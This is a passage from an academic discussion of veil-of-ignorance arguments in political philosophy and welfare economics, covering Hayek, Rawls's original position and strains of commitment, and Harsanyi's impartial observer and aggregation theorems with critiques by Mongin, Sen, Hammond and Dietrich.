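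This is less of a problem for Yeager than it may seem because, like Hayek, he does not try to justify every rule at once. In one of Hayek's examples of an improvement, custom lets landowners drain water onto their neighbours' fields. One considerate owner stops, his neighbours find it easier to plan, and others copy him. Yeager could approve of this change while taking the law of property for granted, as Hayek did.

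They might still disagree about why it is an improvement. A utilitarian would say it makes people happier. Lister thinks Hayek cared more about people's opportunities than about whether they satisfy their preferences, so a man who wastes excellent chances is no evidence against the rules he lives under. If Lister is right, the criterion is consequentialist but not utilitarian in Harsanyi's sense.

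A Kantian reading would begin with Hayek's insistence that rules should apply equally to everyone. Hayek borrowed Kant's test of whether we could will that everybody follow a rule. The established barbers would probably fail it, because they would not want bakers and plumbers to exclude competitors as well. But Hayek took the test to mean that a new rule must be compatible with the rules we already accept, so we cannot use it to judge a whole tradition from outside.

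His most striking example is an old man in an Arctic community who has agreed, as custom requires, to stay behind and die when the others leave on the winter migration. Hayek thought it would be wrong to revive him unless the rescuer was able and willing to take him to a wholly different society and provide for him there. Kant would probably have disagreed, since he thought moral rules bind every rational being.

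Kant's test also leaves too much undecided to be the basis of the criterion. "Everyone may keep all they earn" and "everyone must pay a tenth of their earnings towards schools" both apply to all alike. To choose between them we need a further standard, and the chances of a person picked at random could provide one.

The economist Robert Sugden finds an implicit contract in Hayek, and several passages support this reading. Hayek wrote that people can agree on rules because they do not know whom the rules will favour, and compared this to agreeing to draw lots. He said that we "consent" to rules that improve everybody's chances at the risk of undeserved failure. He also thought that people who have profited from the market must accept its results when they lose, which sounds much like keeping a bargain.

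The rest of his theory fits this reading less well. Hayek believed that most rules of conduct evolved. Groups with useful rules prospered and others imitated them, often without knowing why the rules worked, so nobody had to negotiate them. That does not rule out a hypothetical contract, which nobody needs to have actually made. But Hayek said that our obligation to follow the rules comes from the benefits we owe to the social order, and people can receive benefits without having agreed to anything in return. In his third volume he called widespread agreement "a good though not an infallible test" of whether a rule is just. On that view agreement is evidence that a rule is just but does not make it just, because people could all agree on a rule and be wrong.

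Evolution also could not replace agreement as the source of the rules' authority. Lister notes that slavery seems to have been common in history. A group that keeps slaves may outlast its neighbours even if a child born there at random would have a terrible life. The person-at-random criterion is useful partly because we can use it to condemn rules that have survived.

Lister also imagines the complaint of someone born into the lowest class, who never had the chance to accept or refuse the gamble. A contract theorist could reply that this person would have accepted it before knowing the result. But checking this means asking what one person would choose in ignorance of their position, which is the ignorance test again.

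Hayek therefore gives Yeager a second example, besides Harsanyi, of someone who states an ignorance test without a contract. When Hayek compared the United States, Argentina and Sweden in 1940, he could accept or refuse a place for his children, but he had no say in those countries' rules and nobody with whom to agree on them.

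## Rawls on principles agreed to behind a veil of ignorance

Unlike Hayek, who compared countries for his children on his own, Rawls imagined a group of people who must all accept the same principles before any of them learns what life they will lead. He wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that he wanted to carry the social contract of Locke, Rousseau and Kant to a higher level of abstraction. In those older theories, people typically agree to form a society or accept a government, whereas Rawls's parties agree on principles for judging a society's main institutions, such as the constitution, the law of property and the family. He called these institutions the society's basic structure. They have a large and early effect on the life a newborn child can expect.

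Rawls proposed an early form of his principles in a 1958 essay, "Justice as Fairness". The first principle gives everyone who takes part in a practice, such as a legal system, a presumption of equal liberty, and the second determines when an inequality can override it. Rawls had not yet introduced the veil, so the people he imagined knew their own circumstances, but they also knew that any principle they accepted would bind them later, in circumstances they could not foresee. A farmer with a full barn therefore had some reason not to propose that the hungry should look after themselves. The prospect of being bound discouraged people from favouring themselves, and the veil, which Rawls had added by 1971, did so more thoroughly. This raises the question of what the agreement still contributed once the veil was in place.

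### The parties and what they know

Rawls called the imagined situation the original position. The parties in it have consistent preferences and choose effective means to their ends. They are also "mutually disinterested", meaning none of them tries to help or harm the others. This does not make them selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the original position compares them to trustees, who must do their best for their own clients and may not sacrifice a client's interests to be generous to someone else's client. They feel no envy, so none would turn down a gain because a neighbour gained more. Rawls thought of them as something like heads of families who care about their descendants. Otherwise, since they know they all live at the same time, they could agree to save nothing for later generations.

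Behind the veil of ignorance, Rawls's parties know less than Vickrey's immigrant or Hayek's parents. They do not know their class, talents or aims, whether they enjoy taking risks, which generation they belong to or how rich their society is. They do know the general facts of economics and psychology, and that resources are moderately scarce, so people need to cooperate but will make competing claims. A party knows, for instance, that few people will train for ten years without some reward, but not whether she will be a surgeon or a patient, or whether her society has any hospitals.

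Rawls wanted the veil of ignorance to hide facts that people could use to bargain for unfair terms. He criticised an example by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who had used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both men played at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to both playing. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thought this was clearly wrong, and he seems right, because tolerating noise gives Matthew little claim to extra evenings. Behind the veil, neither man would know which instrument he played, so neither could make the threat.

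The same thing can happen with a constitution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke's contractors know their sex and their wealth, so most of them could accept a state in which only men with enough property vote.

### Comparing lives by primary goods

Because the parties do not know what they want from life, Rawls had them compare the positions they might occupy by primary goods, the things a rational person would want whatever else they wanted. He listed rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and a sense of one's own worth. Someone who turns out to be a monk may not want much money, but he can refuse it, so the parties lose nothing by trying to secure more.

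If the pilot and the walker each have $50,000, Harsanyi's chooser sees a miserable pilot and a contented walker, but Rawls's parties compare primary goods and so see two people with equal incomes. Rawls assumed that people can adjust their aims to what they can expect to have, so a just society need not measure how satisfied each of them is. This answers the complaint that the walker should not have to pay for the pilot's expensive hobby. It is much less convincing for someone who spends most of her income on medical care, since she cannot adjust her medical needs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Rawls left support for people with severe disabilities to separate principles, which he did not specify.

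Rawls also hoped to avoid some of the difficulty of comparing people's utilities. Once the parties know which group is worst off, they only have to ask whether a change makes that group better or worse off, not by how much. They still have to decide whether its members would prefer a little more income or a little more authority at work. Rawls admitted that this judgment relies on intuition.

### The two principles

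The parties choose from a given list of principles that includes classical and average utilitarianism, perfectionism (the view that a society should promote human excellence, for example in art and science), several mixed views and Rawls's own two principles. They compare the candidates in pairs until one remains that they all prefer.

Under Rawls's first principle, everyone has the same basic liberties, which are as extensive as they can be while remaining equal for all. They include freedom of speech and conscience, the right to vote, the right to hold personal property and freedom from arbitrary arrest. His second principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged (the difference principle) and are attached to positions that everyone has a fair opportunity to obtain. The first principle takes priority over the second, so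 a government could not pay poor people to give up their right to vote, even if they would gladly accept.

In Rawls's simple argument for these principles, a party begins with equality because she cannot reasonably expect more than an equal share of the primary goods and has no reason to accept less. But suppose equal pay would give everyone $30,000, while paying engineers $60,000 would attract enough of them to raise everyone else's pay to $35,000. Only an envious person would object to the unequal pay. If several unequal arrangements would benefit everyone, the parties choose between them from the point of view of whoever would be worst off.

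Harsanyi's observer would want to know the odds of being an engineer, but Rawls did not let the parties behind the veil estimate them. He held that a probability can justify a decision only if it rests on particular facts, such as a count of the coloured balls in an urn, and the veil hides those facts. The parties could still treat every position as equally likely, as someone who knows nothing about an urn might treat every colour, but Rawls thought this too weak a basis for a choice that will govern their whole lives and their descendants' lives.

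Assuming an equal chance of occupying each position would have a factual basis if people moved between positions at random, often enough for their gains and losses to even out. Rawls thought that Edgeworth's argument for utilitarianism needed an assumption like this, and that the assumption was plainly false. For example, if a country removes its tariffs on imported food, landowners may become permanently worse off relative to industrial workers. Rawls suggested that, without known probabilities, the parties have reason to protect themselves against the worst position, and he compared their choice to maximin. Harsanyi attacked this comparison.

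### Rawls on Vickrey and Harsanyi

Rawls wrote in a note that the veil of ignorance was so natural a condition that something like it "must have occurred to many", and that the closest explicit statement of it he knew was in Harsanyi's 1953 paper.

Rawls used Vickrey's 1960 paper to build the case for average utilitarianism in stages. At first, a newcomer choosing between societies knows his own abilities and can predict fairly well how he would do in each. Next, he no longer knows his abilities and supposes he has an equal chance of filling each position. Finally, he no longer knows his preferences either, and supposes he might be anyone, with that person's tastes. He is now in the same situation as Harsanyi's chooser, and his prospects are best in the society with the highest average utility.

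Rawls accepted the arithmetic but thought the last stage made it meaningless. An ordinary gambler compares the possible prizes by his own aims. At the last stage, the newcomer judges the pilot's life by the pilot's aims and the walker's by the walker's, and has no aims of his own with which to compare them. Rawls concluded that the resulting figure only looks like an expected utility. Harsanyi thought people can make such comparisons because their basic reactions are similar, so Rawls's objection is only as strong as the case against extended preferences.

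Rawls also made a remark here that suits Yeager rather well. He wrote that some form of contract theory offers a way to argue for average utilitarianism over the classical kind, and asked how else anyone could account for it. Since the newcomer chooses alone, "contract" can mean little more here than a choice made in ignorance. But Rawls added later in the same chapter that general principles and limited information are not enough to define his original position, and that the argument for average utility proves this. The original position also requires a collective agreement. Rawls therefore knew that a solitary chooser could use something like his veil, and he thought the agreement distinguished his theory.

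### Whether identical parties can agree

The case against Rawls begins with the veil of ignorance. Behind it, the parties have the same information and the same motives, so any one of them would make the same choice alone. They also cannot bargain, because a party who threatened to hold out for better terms would not know which terms were better for her.

Rawls accepted nearly all of this. He said we can view the choice "from the standpoint of one person selected at random". He imagined a referee who carries proposals between the parties and announces when they have reached an understanding, but admitted that the referee would be superfluous. A hundred people who correctly add up the same column of figures will all get the same total, but they have not agreed on it the way a buyer and a seller agree on a price.

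The philosopher Jean Hampton argued in *Contracts and Choices* (1980) that no agreement on the two principles occurs in the original position and, more surprisingly, that none should. Rawls's treatment of the two musicians gives some support to her second claim. To have something to negotiate about, the parties would need to know how they differ, and then they could use those differences as Matthew used his tolerance for noise.

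Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, also observe that we can think of the original position as one impartial observer choosing principles. They say Rawls himself conceived of it as a forum where many people bargain, which is misleading because he wrote that the parties have "no basis for bargaining in the usual sense".

The economist Sidney Alexander raised the related difficulty of how to turn the claims of many people into one judgement. Rawls (1974), in *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave*, discussed this as the conflation problem and answered that anyone who picks a parameter for combining the claims, such as a weight for the worst off, already presupposes a conception of justice. A contract requires everyone's consent instead of a formula, and the power to refuse consent protects people whose interests differ. But parties who cannot tell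 their interests apart will never use that power against one another, so a contract between them does not seem to avoid the problem.

Not every contract is a bargain, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Hampton with the examples of marriage and the Mayflower Compact of 1620, in which settlers in America pledged to form a political body and make just laws for it. The parties to such agreements exchange commitments, not goods. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a contract must involve haggling, but it does not yet show that the parties' pledge affects what they choose. Each might work out the best principles alone and then promise to follow them.

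Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody, which makes the contract harder to defend. He described a poker game in which the players discover halfway through a hand that the deck is one card short. One player wants to abandon the hand, and another refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player can say that the other would certainly have agreed to abandon such hands if someone had raised the question before the game. But he would have agreed because abandoning the hand is fair and sensible, which is already a reason to do it, so the hypothetical agreement adds no further reason.

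Dworkin also considered whether the veil shows that the two principles are in everyone's interest. He distinguished a person's antecedent interest, which depends on what they know when they choose, from their actual interest. It may be sensible to sell a ticket on a long shot for twice its price before a race, but that does not make it fair for someone to take the ticket for that sum when the horse is about to win. Similarly, a talented person might have accepted the difference principle behind the veil and still ask why that should count against her now.

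Rawls had accepted part of this point in advance. He imagined a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the greatest average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen average utility behind the veil even at the risk of being a slave himself. Rawls thought the slaves have to show that the parties would reject the slaveholder's principle. They should not reply that nobody ever took this gamble, because nobody ever made Rawls's agreement either. Rawls admitted that he had got this wrong in an earlier essay.

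Whether the agreement matters therefore depends on the parties' reasons. If each party has the same reasons that one person would have alone, the agreement neither binds anyone nor changes the result.

### Taking a risk and promising to live with it

Rawls thought that the agreement does change the result. In his discussion of the main grounds for the two principles, he wrote that "the concept of a contract has a definite role", because it limits what the parties can choose. He had three features of the agreement in mind:

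- It is final. The parties make it once and cannot reopen it when they find out who they are.
- It is public. Everyone will know which principles their institutions follow.
- The parties make it in good faith. They may accept a principle only if they have reason to believe that they could keep to it in any position they might turn out to occupy.

Rawls used the phrase "strains of commitment" for the difficulty of keeping to a principle when things go badly. People often take risks that they could not honestly promise to live with. For example, a student might take a job on a fishing boat intending to leave at the first port if she hates it, but she could not honestly sign on for two years with that intention.

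In a worked example, a society of 100 people has to choose between two labour laws. A bonded-labour law forces ten people to work all their lives for masters they cannot leave. Each of the ten has a utility of 1, and the other ninety, who live comfortably on their work, have 10. A free-labour law gives everyone 8. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the hundred gets

(0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 1) = 9.1

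from bonded labour and 8 from free labour. A lone gambler who maximises expected utility will choose bonded labour.

The gambler need not intend to accept the result. If he turns out to be one of the ten, he can try to run away, and this would not show that he chose dishonestly. A party to Rawls's agreement must promise the other ninety-nine that she will stay and uphold the law. Rawls doubted that anyone could promise this in good faith, especially when she would always remember that she could have had free labour instead. If she cannot, the parties must reject bonded labour, however high its average.

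A utilitarian can answer that the figures leave out the runaways. Suppose the ninety have to pay for guards, which costs each of them 1.5. The average under bonded labour falls to

(0.9 × 8.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 7.75

and the gambler also prefers free labour. This is a fair reply, and it means that some of Rawls's case against utilitarianism needs no contract. But it depends on the price of guards. If they cost each of the ninety only 0.5, the average is 8.65, and the gambler goes back to bonded labour. The party to the agreement does not, because cheap guards make it harder to escape but no easier to accept the law willingly.

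Just laws impose strains too, since former masters must accept a large loss when a society abolishes bonded labour. Rawls replied that they will know they could not have kept their position anyway. That is a poor answer, because a well-guarded labourer could likewise tell himself that he could not have had a better position. A better answer is that the former master keeps his liberties and has a utility of 8, whereas the labourer has no liberty and little else.

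The argument from the strains of commitment rules out bonded labour more clearly than it supports the difference principle. Suppose a third law protects everyone's liberties and gives ten people a utility of 6 and the rest 9. The average is 8.7, above 8, and a person with 6 could probably keep her promise to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls found such mixed views, which maximise average utility above a guaranteed minimum, much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism. He argued that the poorest people in such a society would become resentful and withdraw from public life, because others could prosper at their expense. That may well happen in some countries, but it is a claim about psychology, and it is less plausible if the minimum is generous.

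Publicity excludes a different kind of society, one that hides the principle it is run on. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that it might sometimes be best if only an enlightened few knew that utilitarianism was true. A lone chooser could therefore pick a society in which everyone believes in inviolable rights, while officials secretly violate them whenever this increases average utility. People who make a public agreement cannot choose such a society. Rawls added that public utilitarianism would damage people's self-respect, because those with worse prospects would know that their society had lowered their prospects to benefit others. A utilitarian can include this damage in the calculation, as with the guards, but under Rawls's condition cannot avoid it by hiding the principle.

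In his 1974 reply, Rawls discussed the contract condition and the strains of commitment together. He also insisted that the parties are cautious because of their situation, not because he assumed they had a cautious temperament. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, he invoked a contract because it corresponds to a feature of a well-ordered society, in which everyone accepts the same principles and knows that everyone else accepts them. Rawls's theory therefore contains two agreements, one that the imaginary parties make behind the veil and one that real citizens, who know who they are, would have to be able to make.

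### One chooser under the same conditions

We could impose all of these conditions on the lone gambler, so that his choice is final, everyone will know which principle he chose, and he may consider only laws that people could willingly keep whatever their position. He would reject bonded labour, because the ten labourers could not willingly accept it, and then choose the best of the remaining laws. If he ranked them as Rawls's parties do, he would reach the same result, since each party was already reasoning this way by herself.

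Two of the conditions, finality and publicity, do not need an agreement to justify them. Many choices people make alone are final, such as an emigrant's decision to spend her last savings on a one-way ticket. People who reject contract theory can also require publicity. The philosopher Richard Brandt held that a society should publicly recognise its moral code, and that the best code is the one that maximises average utility. Rawls found the publicity condition in Kant's idea of a moral law.

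Good faith is harder to transfer to the case of a lone gambler, who has no obvious reason to reject a law merely because he might later be unwilling to keep it. A woman who resolves to run every morning can let herself off when it rains, but if she has promised to run with a friend, she needs the friend's permission. The gambler has promised nobody anything, so he can take the better odds and deal with bad luck when it comes. Making his choice irreversible would not change this, just as a patient who has swallowed a risky medicine and cannot take it back does not have to approve of its effects.

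We could instead tell the gambler that the ten labourers will be real people, and that the law ought to be one each of them could accept. This seems a good reason, but it no longer concerns the gambler's own prospects. Harsanyi's observer also counts the labourers' misery in full when he takes the average. He would ask why ten people's inability to accept a law should outweigh what ninety others gain from it. To answer him, we have to say that a law needs a justification that each person could accept separately, and that benefits to others are not always enough. Rawls got this requirement from the idea of an agreement. Someone who accepts the requirement can apply it alone, but it doesn't follow from ignorance of one's position.

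Claim 2 is therefore correct about the agreement as an event, since Hampton is right that the parties do nothing together that one of them could not do alone. But the claim is wrong if it means that the idea of agreement has no effect on Rawls's principles, because the requirement of good faith can exclude a law that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would favour.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thought Rawls should have relied on this requirement directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that most of Rawls's arguments depend on what reasonable members of a well-ordered society could accept, and that self-interested choice behind a veil distracts from this. Scanlon's own theory asks which rules nobody could reasonably reject, and the people in it know who they are. He kept the agreement and dropped the ignorance test, the reverse of what Harsanyi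 did. Rawls worried that people who know their own circumstances could settle only a few obvious cases unanimously.

Rawls gave fairly modest reasons for using the word "contract". He said that it suggests a plurality of people, terms that all of them can accept and public knowledge of those terms, and that it acknowledges a long tradition. He even allowed that an ideally rational and impartial spectator might approve of exactly those societies that satisfy his two principles. But he objected that impartiality alone does not determine what the spectator will approve of, and that adding perfect sympathy makes the spectator a classical utilitarian. We could instead imagine a spectator who asks whether the person in each position could willingly keep the rules. This spectator, still judging alone, would reject bonded labour even if guards were cheap.

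## What can be proved from an equal chance of being anyone

Rawls was right that impartiality alone does not determine what a spectator will approve of. Harsanyi relied on further assumptions to get from impartiality to average utilitarianism, and he did not state all of them. His 1953 paper contains no symbols, and Mongin found that even the formal version of 1977 omits an assumption it needs. Mongin's reconstruction, known as the impartial observer theorem, lists the assumptions separately, so we can ask which of them a reader has to accept.

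The theorem relies on the theory of choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions will rank those lotteries by expected utility. The least obvious condition is independence, which requires, for example, that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefer an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, credit Harsanyi with bringing this theory into the study of social welfare when most economists ignored risk.

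### Four assumptions and a short proof

Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a library. In state x it builds the pool, and in state y the library. To keep the arithmetic short, the town has two residents, Anna, who swims, and Ben, who reads. An observer who might turn out to be either of them has four possible lives to compare, and we can write v(x, Anna) for the utility she attaches to being Anna in the town with the pool. Her utilities are:

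| | Being Anna | Being Ben |
|---|---|---|
| State x (pool) | 4 | 0 |
| State y (library) | 1 | 2 |

For a society of n people, Mongin's version of Harsanyi's theorem needs four assumptions:

- Expected utility: every observer ranks lotteries over possible lives by expected utility. A chance p of being Anna in state x and a chance 1 − p of being Ben in state x is therefore worth p × v(x, Anna) + (1 − p) × v(x, Ben).
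- Equal chance: an observer judges x morally better than y exactly when she prefers L(x) to L(y), where L(x) is the lottery that gives her a chance of 1/n of being each person in state x.
- Respect for each person's own preferences: for any person j, v(x, j) is greater than v(y, j) exactly when j prefers x to y.
- Shared extended preferences: if one observer prefers one lottery over lives to another, every observer does.

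The proof takes a few lines. Pick any observer's function v, and let uⱼ(x) stand for v(x, j). Because observers respect people's own preferences, uⱼ correctly represents how person j ranks the states. Because all observers share the same extended preferences, the same v will do for all of them. By the equal-chance assumption, the moral value of x, written w(x), is the utility of the lottery L(x). And because that utility is an expected utility,

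w(x) = (1/n) × [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)].

This is the average utility of the people in state x. The average is (4 + 0)/2 = 2 for the pool and (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 for the library, so every observer judges that the town should build the pool.

### What each assumption contributes

Without the assumption of expected utility, an equal chance of being anyone no longer implies that the observer should add up utilities. She can accept that she has an equal chance of being Anna or Ben and still use maximin, in which case she will choose the library, where the worse life has a utility of 1 instead of 0. Critics who side with Rawls often reject equal chances and expected utility together, but Mongin points out that they are separate assumptions.

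Without the equal-chance assumption we still get a weighted sum, but the weights can be anything. An observer with a chance p of being Anna values the pool at 4p and the library at p + 2(1 − p), so she prefers the pool only if p is above 0.4. Mongin doubts that ignorance can justify setting p at 0.5. In Bayesian decision theory, probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, and most versions of the theory require them to be consistent but not equal. Mongin therefore proves a version of the theorem in which each observer has her own probabilities and gives people unequal weights. He also considers using the actual frequency of the circumstances that shape people's tastes, which would also normally make the weights unequal.

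We could also defend equal chances as a requirement to treat people equally. Mongin doesn't object to that requirement, but he observes that anyone who starts from it has already assumed the equal weights in the conclusion. He seems right about this. His point doesn't weaken the case for counting people equally, but it means the proof adds nothing to that case.

Some theorists prefer not to choose particular probabilities. Thibault Gajdos and Feriel Kandil devised a "totally ignorant" observer who considers every possible set of chances and ranks societies by a weighted average of Harsanyi's criterion and Rawls's (mentioned in Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2011, *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*). With equal weights, the pool scores (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and the library (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25, so the library ranks higher.

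The requirement to respect people's own preferences makes the average depend on what the people in the society want. Suppose an observer believes that reading improves everybody and sets v(y, Anna) at 5, although Anna would much rather swim. The other three assumptions allow this. The observer would still calculate an average, but of her own opinions about how Anna and Ben ought to live.

Shared extended preferences are the assumption that Harsanyi left out. Without it, each observer i has a separate formula,

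wᵢ(x) = (1/n) × [uᵢ₁(x) + uᵢ₂(x) + … + uᵢₙ(x)],

where uᵢⱼ is the utility that observer i attaches to being person j. All these observers respect people's own preferences, but that only settles comparisons within one life. Mongin borrows an example from Sen, in which a devout Hindu might have to eat beef and a devout Muslim might have to eat pork. Respect for their preferences tells an observer that each would rather avoid this, but not which would be worse.

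Harsanyi thought that observers who knew enough psychology would agree. If the same psychological laws govern everybody, any two observers who know what has shaped Ben's tastes should reach the same figure for how well a library satisfies him. Mongin grants this, though it is far-fetched, but replies that predicting how satisfied people will be is different from preferring to be one of them. In his variation on a fable by La Fontaine, a rich, anxious banker would prefer to be a poor, cheerful shoemaker and the shoemaker would prefer to be the banker, even though each may know exactly what the other's life is like.

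The reply is convincing, because neither man has made a mistake that more psychology could correct. We could instead read the numbers as measures of how well each life goes, whatever anyone prefers, and observers might then agree on them. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is about preferences, so we would need a new argument for taking the expected value of these numbers. Mongin thinks this argument would be philosophical and not a theorem.

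### Whose attitude to risk?

Vickrey's version of the theorem uses the observer's own tastes throughout. If x₁ is the first person's income in state x, x₂ the second person's and so on, observer i calculates

wᵢ(x) = (1/n) × [uᵢ(x₁) + uᵢ(x₂) + … + uᵢ(xₙ)].

Here one function, uᵢ, applies to everybody's income, so Vickrey had to assume that all observers have the same attitude to risk, the assumption Pattanaik criticised.

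Pattanaik thought that Harsanyi's version also had a problem with attitudes to risk. Anna's and Ben's attitudes show in the gambles each would take as themselves, but the observer faces a gamble between being Anna and being Ben, which neither of them ever faces. As Hammond explains, a utility function derived from Anna's choices covers only lotteries in which she remains Anna. A cautious observer and a bold one may therefore rank the same societies differently, even if both respect every preference that Anna and Ben have.

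Pattanaik concluded that each observer would have a separate moral ranking, and he suggested combining these rankings by means of another theorem of Harsanyi's.

### The same sum without ignorance

Harsanyi published this second result, the aggregation theorem, in 1955. Nobody in it is ignorant of their position. In the version given by Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, it has three conditions. Each person's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility, and so does the overall ranking, which orders lotteries from the point of view of society as a whole. The remaining condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, concerns unanimity. If everyone considers one lottery at least as good as another, the overall ranking must agree, and if at least one person also considers it strictly better, it must be better overall. Harsanyi proved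 that the value of a state is then

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

where the weights a₁, a₂ and so on are positive numbers.

To see roughly why, suppose that two lotteries give each person the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so they must be equally good overall. The overall value of a lottery therefore depends only on people's expected utilities. Suppose next that the town tosses a coin to decide between the pool and the library. Anna's expected utility is 2.5, halfway between her 4 and her 1, and Ben's is 1, halfway between his 0 and his 2. The overall value must also be halfway between the values of the pool and the library, because it too is an expected utility. A weighted sum of people's utilities always meets this condition, but squaring the utilities before adding them, for example, would violate it.

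The conclusion, as Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) and others state it, is only a weighted sum, which is weaker than average utilitarianism. The conditions allow Anna to count ten times as much as Ben. In the impartial observer theorem, the equal chance of being anyone rules this out.

Mongin is not persuaded by Pattanaik's plan to apply the aggregation theorem to the observers' moral rankings. He sees no strong reason why unanimity among moral judges should have the same authority as unanimity among people choosing for themselves. If the observers also assign different probabilities, the theorem no longer holds.

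### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that he had proved utilitarianism. They objected to both theorems on the ground that a person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities represent which gambles the person would take and may not measure how well the person's life is going.

Suppose that we could measure welfare directly and that two cautious people each have a utility equal to the square root of their welfare. Each is indifferent between a guaranteed welfare of 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100, because the guaranteed option has a utility of 5, halfway between 0 and 10. One policy gives one person a welfare of 100 and the other 0, while a second gives both 36. The unequal policy produces more total welfare (100 against 72) but less total utility (10 against 12). Harsanyi's formula therefore ranks the equal policy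 higher, whereas Bentham would apparently have chosen the unequal one.

Adding up square roots of welfare, as in this example, gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. Philosophers call the view that such gains matter more "prioritarianism" and usually treat it as a rival to utilitarianism. Sen therefore complained, in a passage quoted by Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" and that his result "asserts a good deal less than classical utilitarianism does".

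Greaves replies that the classical utilitarians had no precise concept either. Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on each person, but he never justified the addition. Greaves thinks that words like "well-being" did not refer to any one exact quantity before the 1940s, so Harsanyi did not confuse utility with welfare. He suggested a way to make a vague word precise, then tested whether utilitarianism was true on that reading. This reply will not satisfy everyone, because a mother may believe, without thinking about gambles, that a holiday would make her son twice as happy as a new coat would. If her belief has a definite meaning, welfare has a scale that does not depend on choices between gambles.

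Fleurbaey and Mongin reply differently. They imagine an observer who adds up welfare in the classical way when there is no risk, and assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries so that it follows expected utility and respects unanimous preferences. These are the conditions of the aggregation theorem, so the classical ranking must match some weighted sum of utilities.

In the example with square roots, this is impossible. A classical observer prefers the unequal policy whichever of the two people gets the 100. If their utilities have weights a and b, then 10a > 6a + 6b and 10b > 6a + 6b. Adding the two inequalities gives 10(a + b) > 12(a + b), which cannot be true of positive weights. The classical utilitarian therefore has to give up either maximising expected welfare or respecting preferences that everyone shares. Suppose a coin toss would give both people 100 or both people 0.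 Its expected total welfare is 100, so someone who maximises expected welfare must prefer it to 36 each, although both people would rather have the 36. Sen and Weymark are right about what Harsanyi proved, but anyone who separates welfare from utility has to explain when a utilitarian may go against what everyone prefers.

The person in Drèze's example of Vickrey's method would accept $50,000 for certain in place of a gamble that pays $60,000 on average. Extra dollars may add less to this person's welfare as they get richer, or the person may dislike being uncertain about how well off they will be. The choice is consistent with either explanation and with any mixture of them. Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, tries to measure the two effects separately.

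Dietrich distinguishes them by assuming that a person's attitude to risk in welfare is constant. If an even chance of a welfare of 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4. This gives the formula

W = log(ρU + 1)/ρ,

where W is welfare, U is utility and ρ is the person's attitude to risk in welfare, which is negative for cautious people. If ρ is zero, welfare and utility are the same, as Harsanyi believed. Two more assumptions determine the measure completely. One is that there are possible situations of every level of welfare, however good or bad. The other sets welfare at 0 in a reference situation, such as life on the poverty line, and sets the rate at which it rises from there. For one standard family of utility functions for money, welfare then rises with the logarithm of wealth, however cautious the person is.

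On this measure, Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism. Dietrich also objects that Harsanyi's argument makes society neutral towards risk in welfare when its members may not be, and proposes that society adopt their average attitude instead. These results assume a constant attitude, which people may well not have. Dietrich concedes that fixing everyone's welfare at the reference point is questionable for comparing people, because it treats them as equally well off there.

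### Choosing the units

Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by three would change neither his choices nor Anna's. With the original figures, the pool has a total of 4 + 0 = 4 and the library has 1 + 2 = 3, so the pool wins. With Ben's utilities tripled, the pool still has 4 + 0 = 4, but the library has 1 + 6 = 7. The town should now build the library, although nothing about Ben has changed.

Hammond points out that if we make everyone else's units small enough, one person's preferences will decide every comparison on a finite list. The aggregation theorem doesn't prevent this, because we can cancel a change in Ben's units by changing his weight. The impartial observer does compare Ben's life with Anna's, but Harsanyi derives her moral ranking only from lotteries with equal chances, and these leave the units open.

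Hammond repairs this by also asking the observer about unequal chances. If she uses the original utilities for the four lives, she will be indifferent between the pool and the library when her chance p of being Anna is 0.4. If she uses the tripled utilities for Ben's life, she will be indifferent when p is two thirds, because then 4p = p + 6(1 − p). Her answer therefore shows how much she thinks Ben's gain from a library matters compared with Anna's gain from a pool. Hammond also lets her choose between different chances of being each person, which shows whose life she would prefer. Once he sets the utility of never existing at zero, these choices determine everything about her utilities except their common unit.

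The repair works for one observer at a time. Another observer may be indifferent at a chance of two thirds where the first was indifferent at 0.4, and Hammond says he has not shown that they must agree. He still thinks the moral question should be asked with equal chances, and uses unequal chances only to find the scale.

The paper *Fair Utilitarianism* sets the units differently, requiring that a transfer from a rich person to a poor one count as an improvement and that a population have lower welfare if its members are more averse to risk. This may be a sensible rule for economists who advise governments. But if we choose units that favour transfers to the poor, we cannot then use the theorem as an independent argument for such transfers.

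### Accidents of birth and chances in life

Suppose Anna and Ben both want the town's only music scholarship, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The town could give it to Anna, or it could toss a coin. Harsanyi's observer has an even chance of the scholarship in both cases, so she is indifferent. Many people would say the coin is fairer, and in 1967 the economist Peter Diamond made a similar objection to the aggregation theorem.

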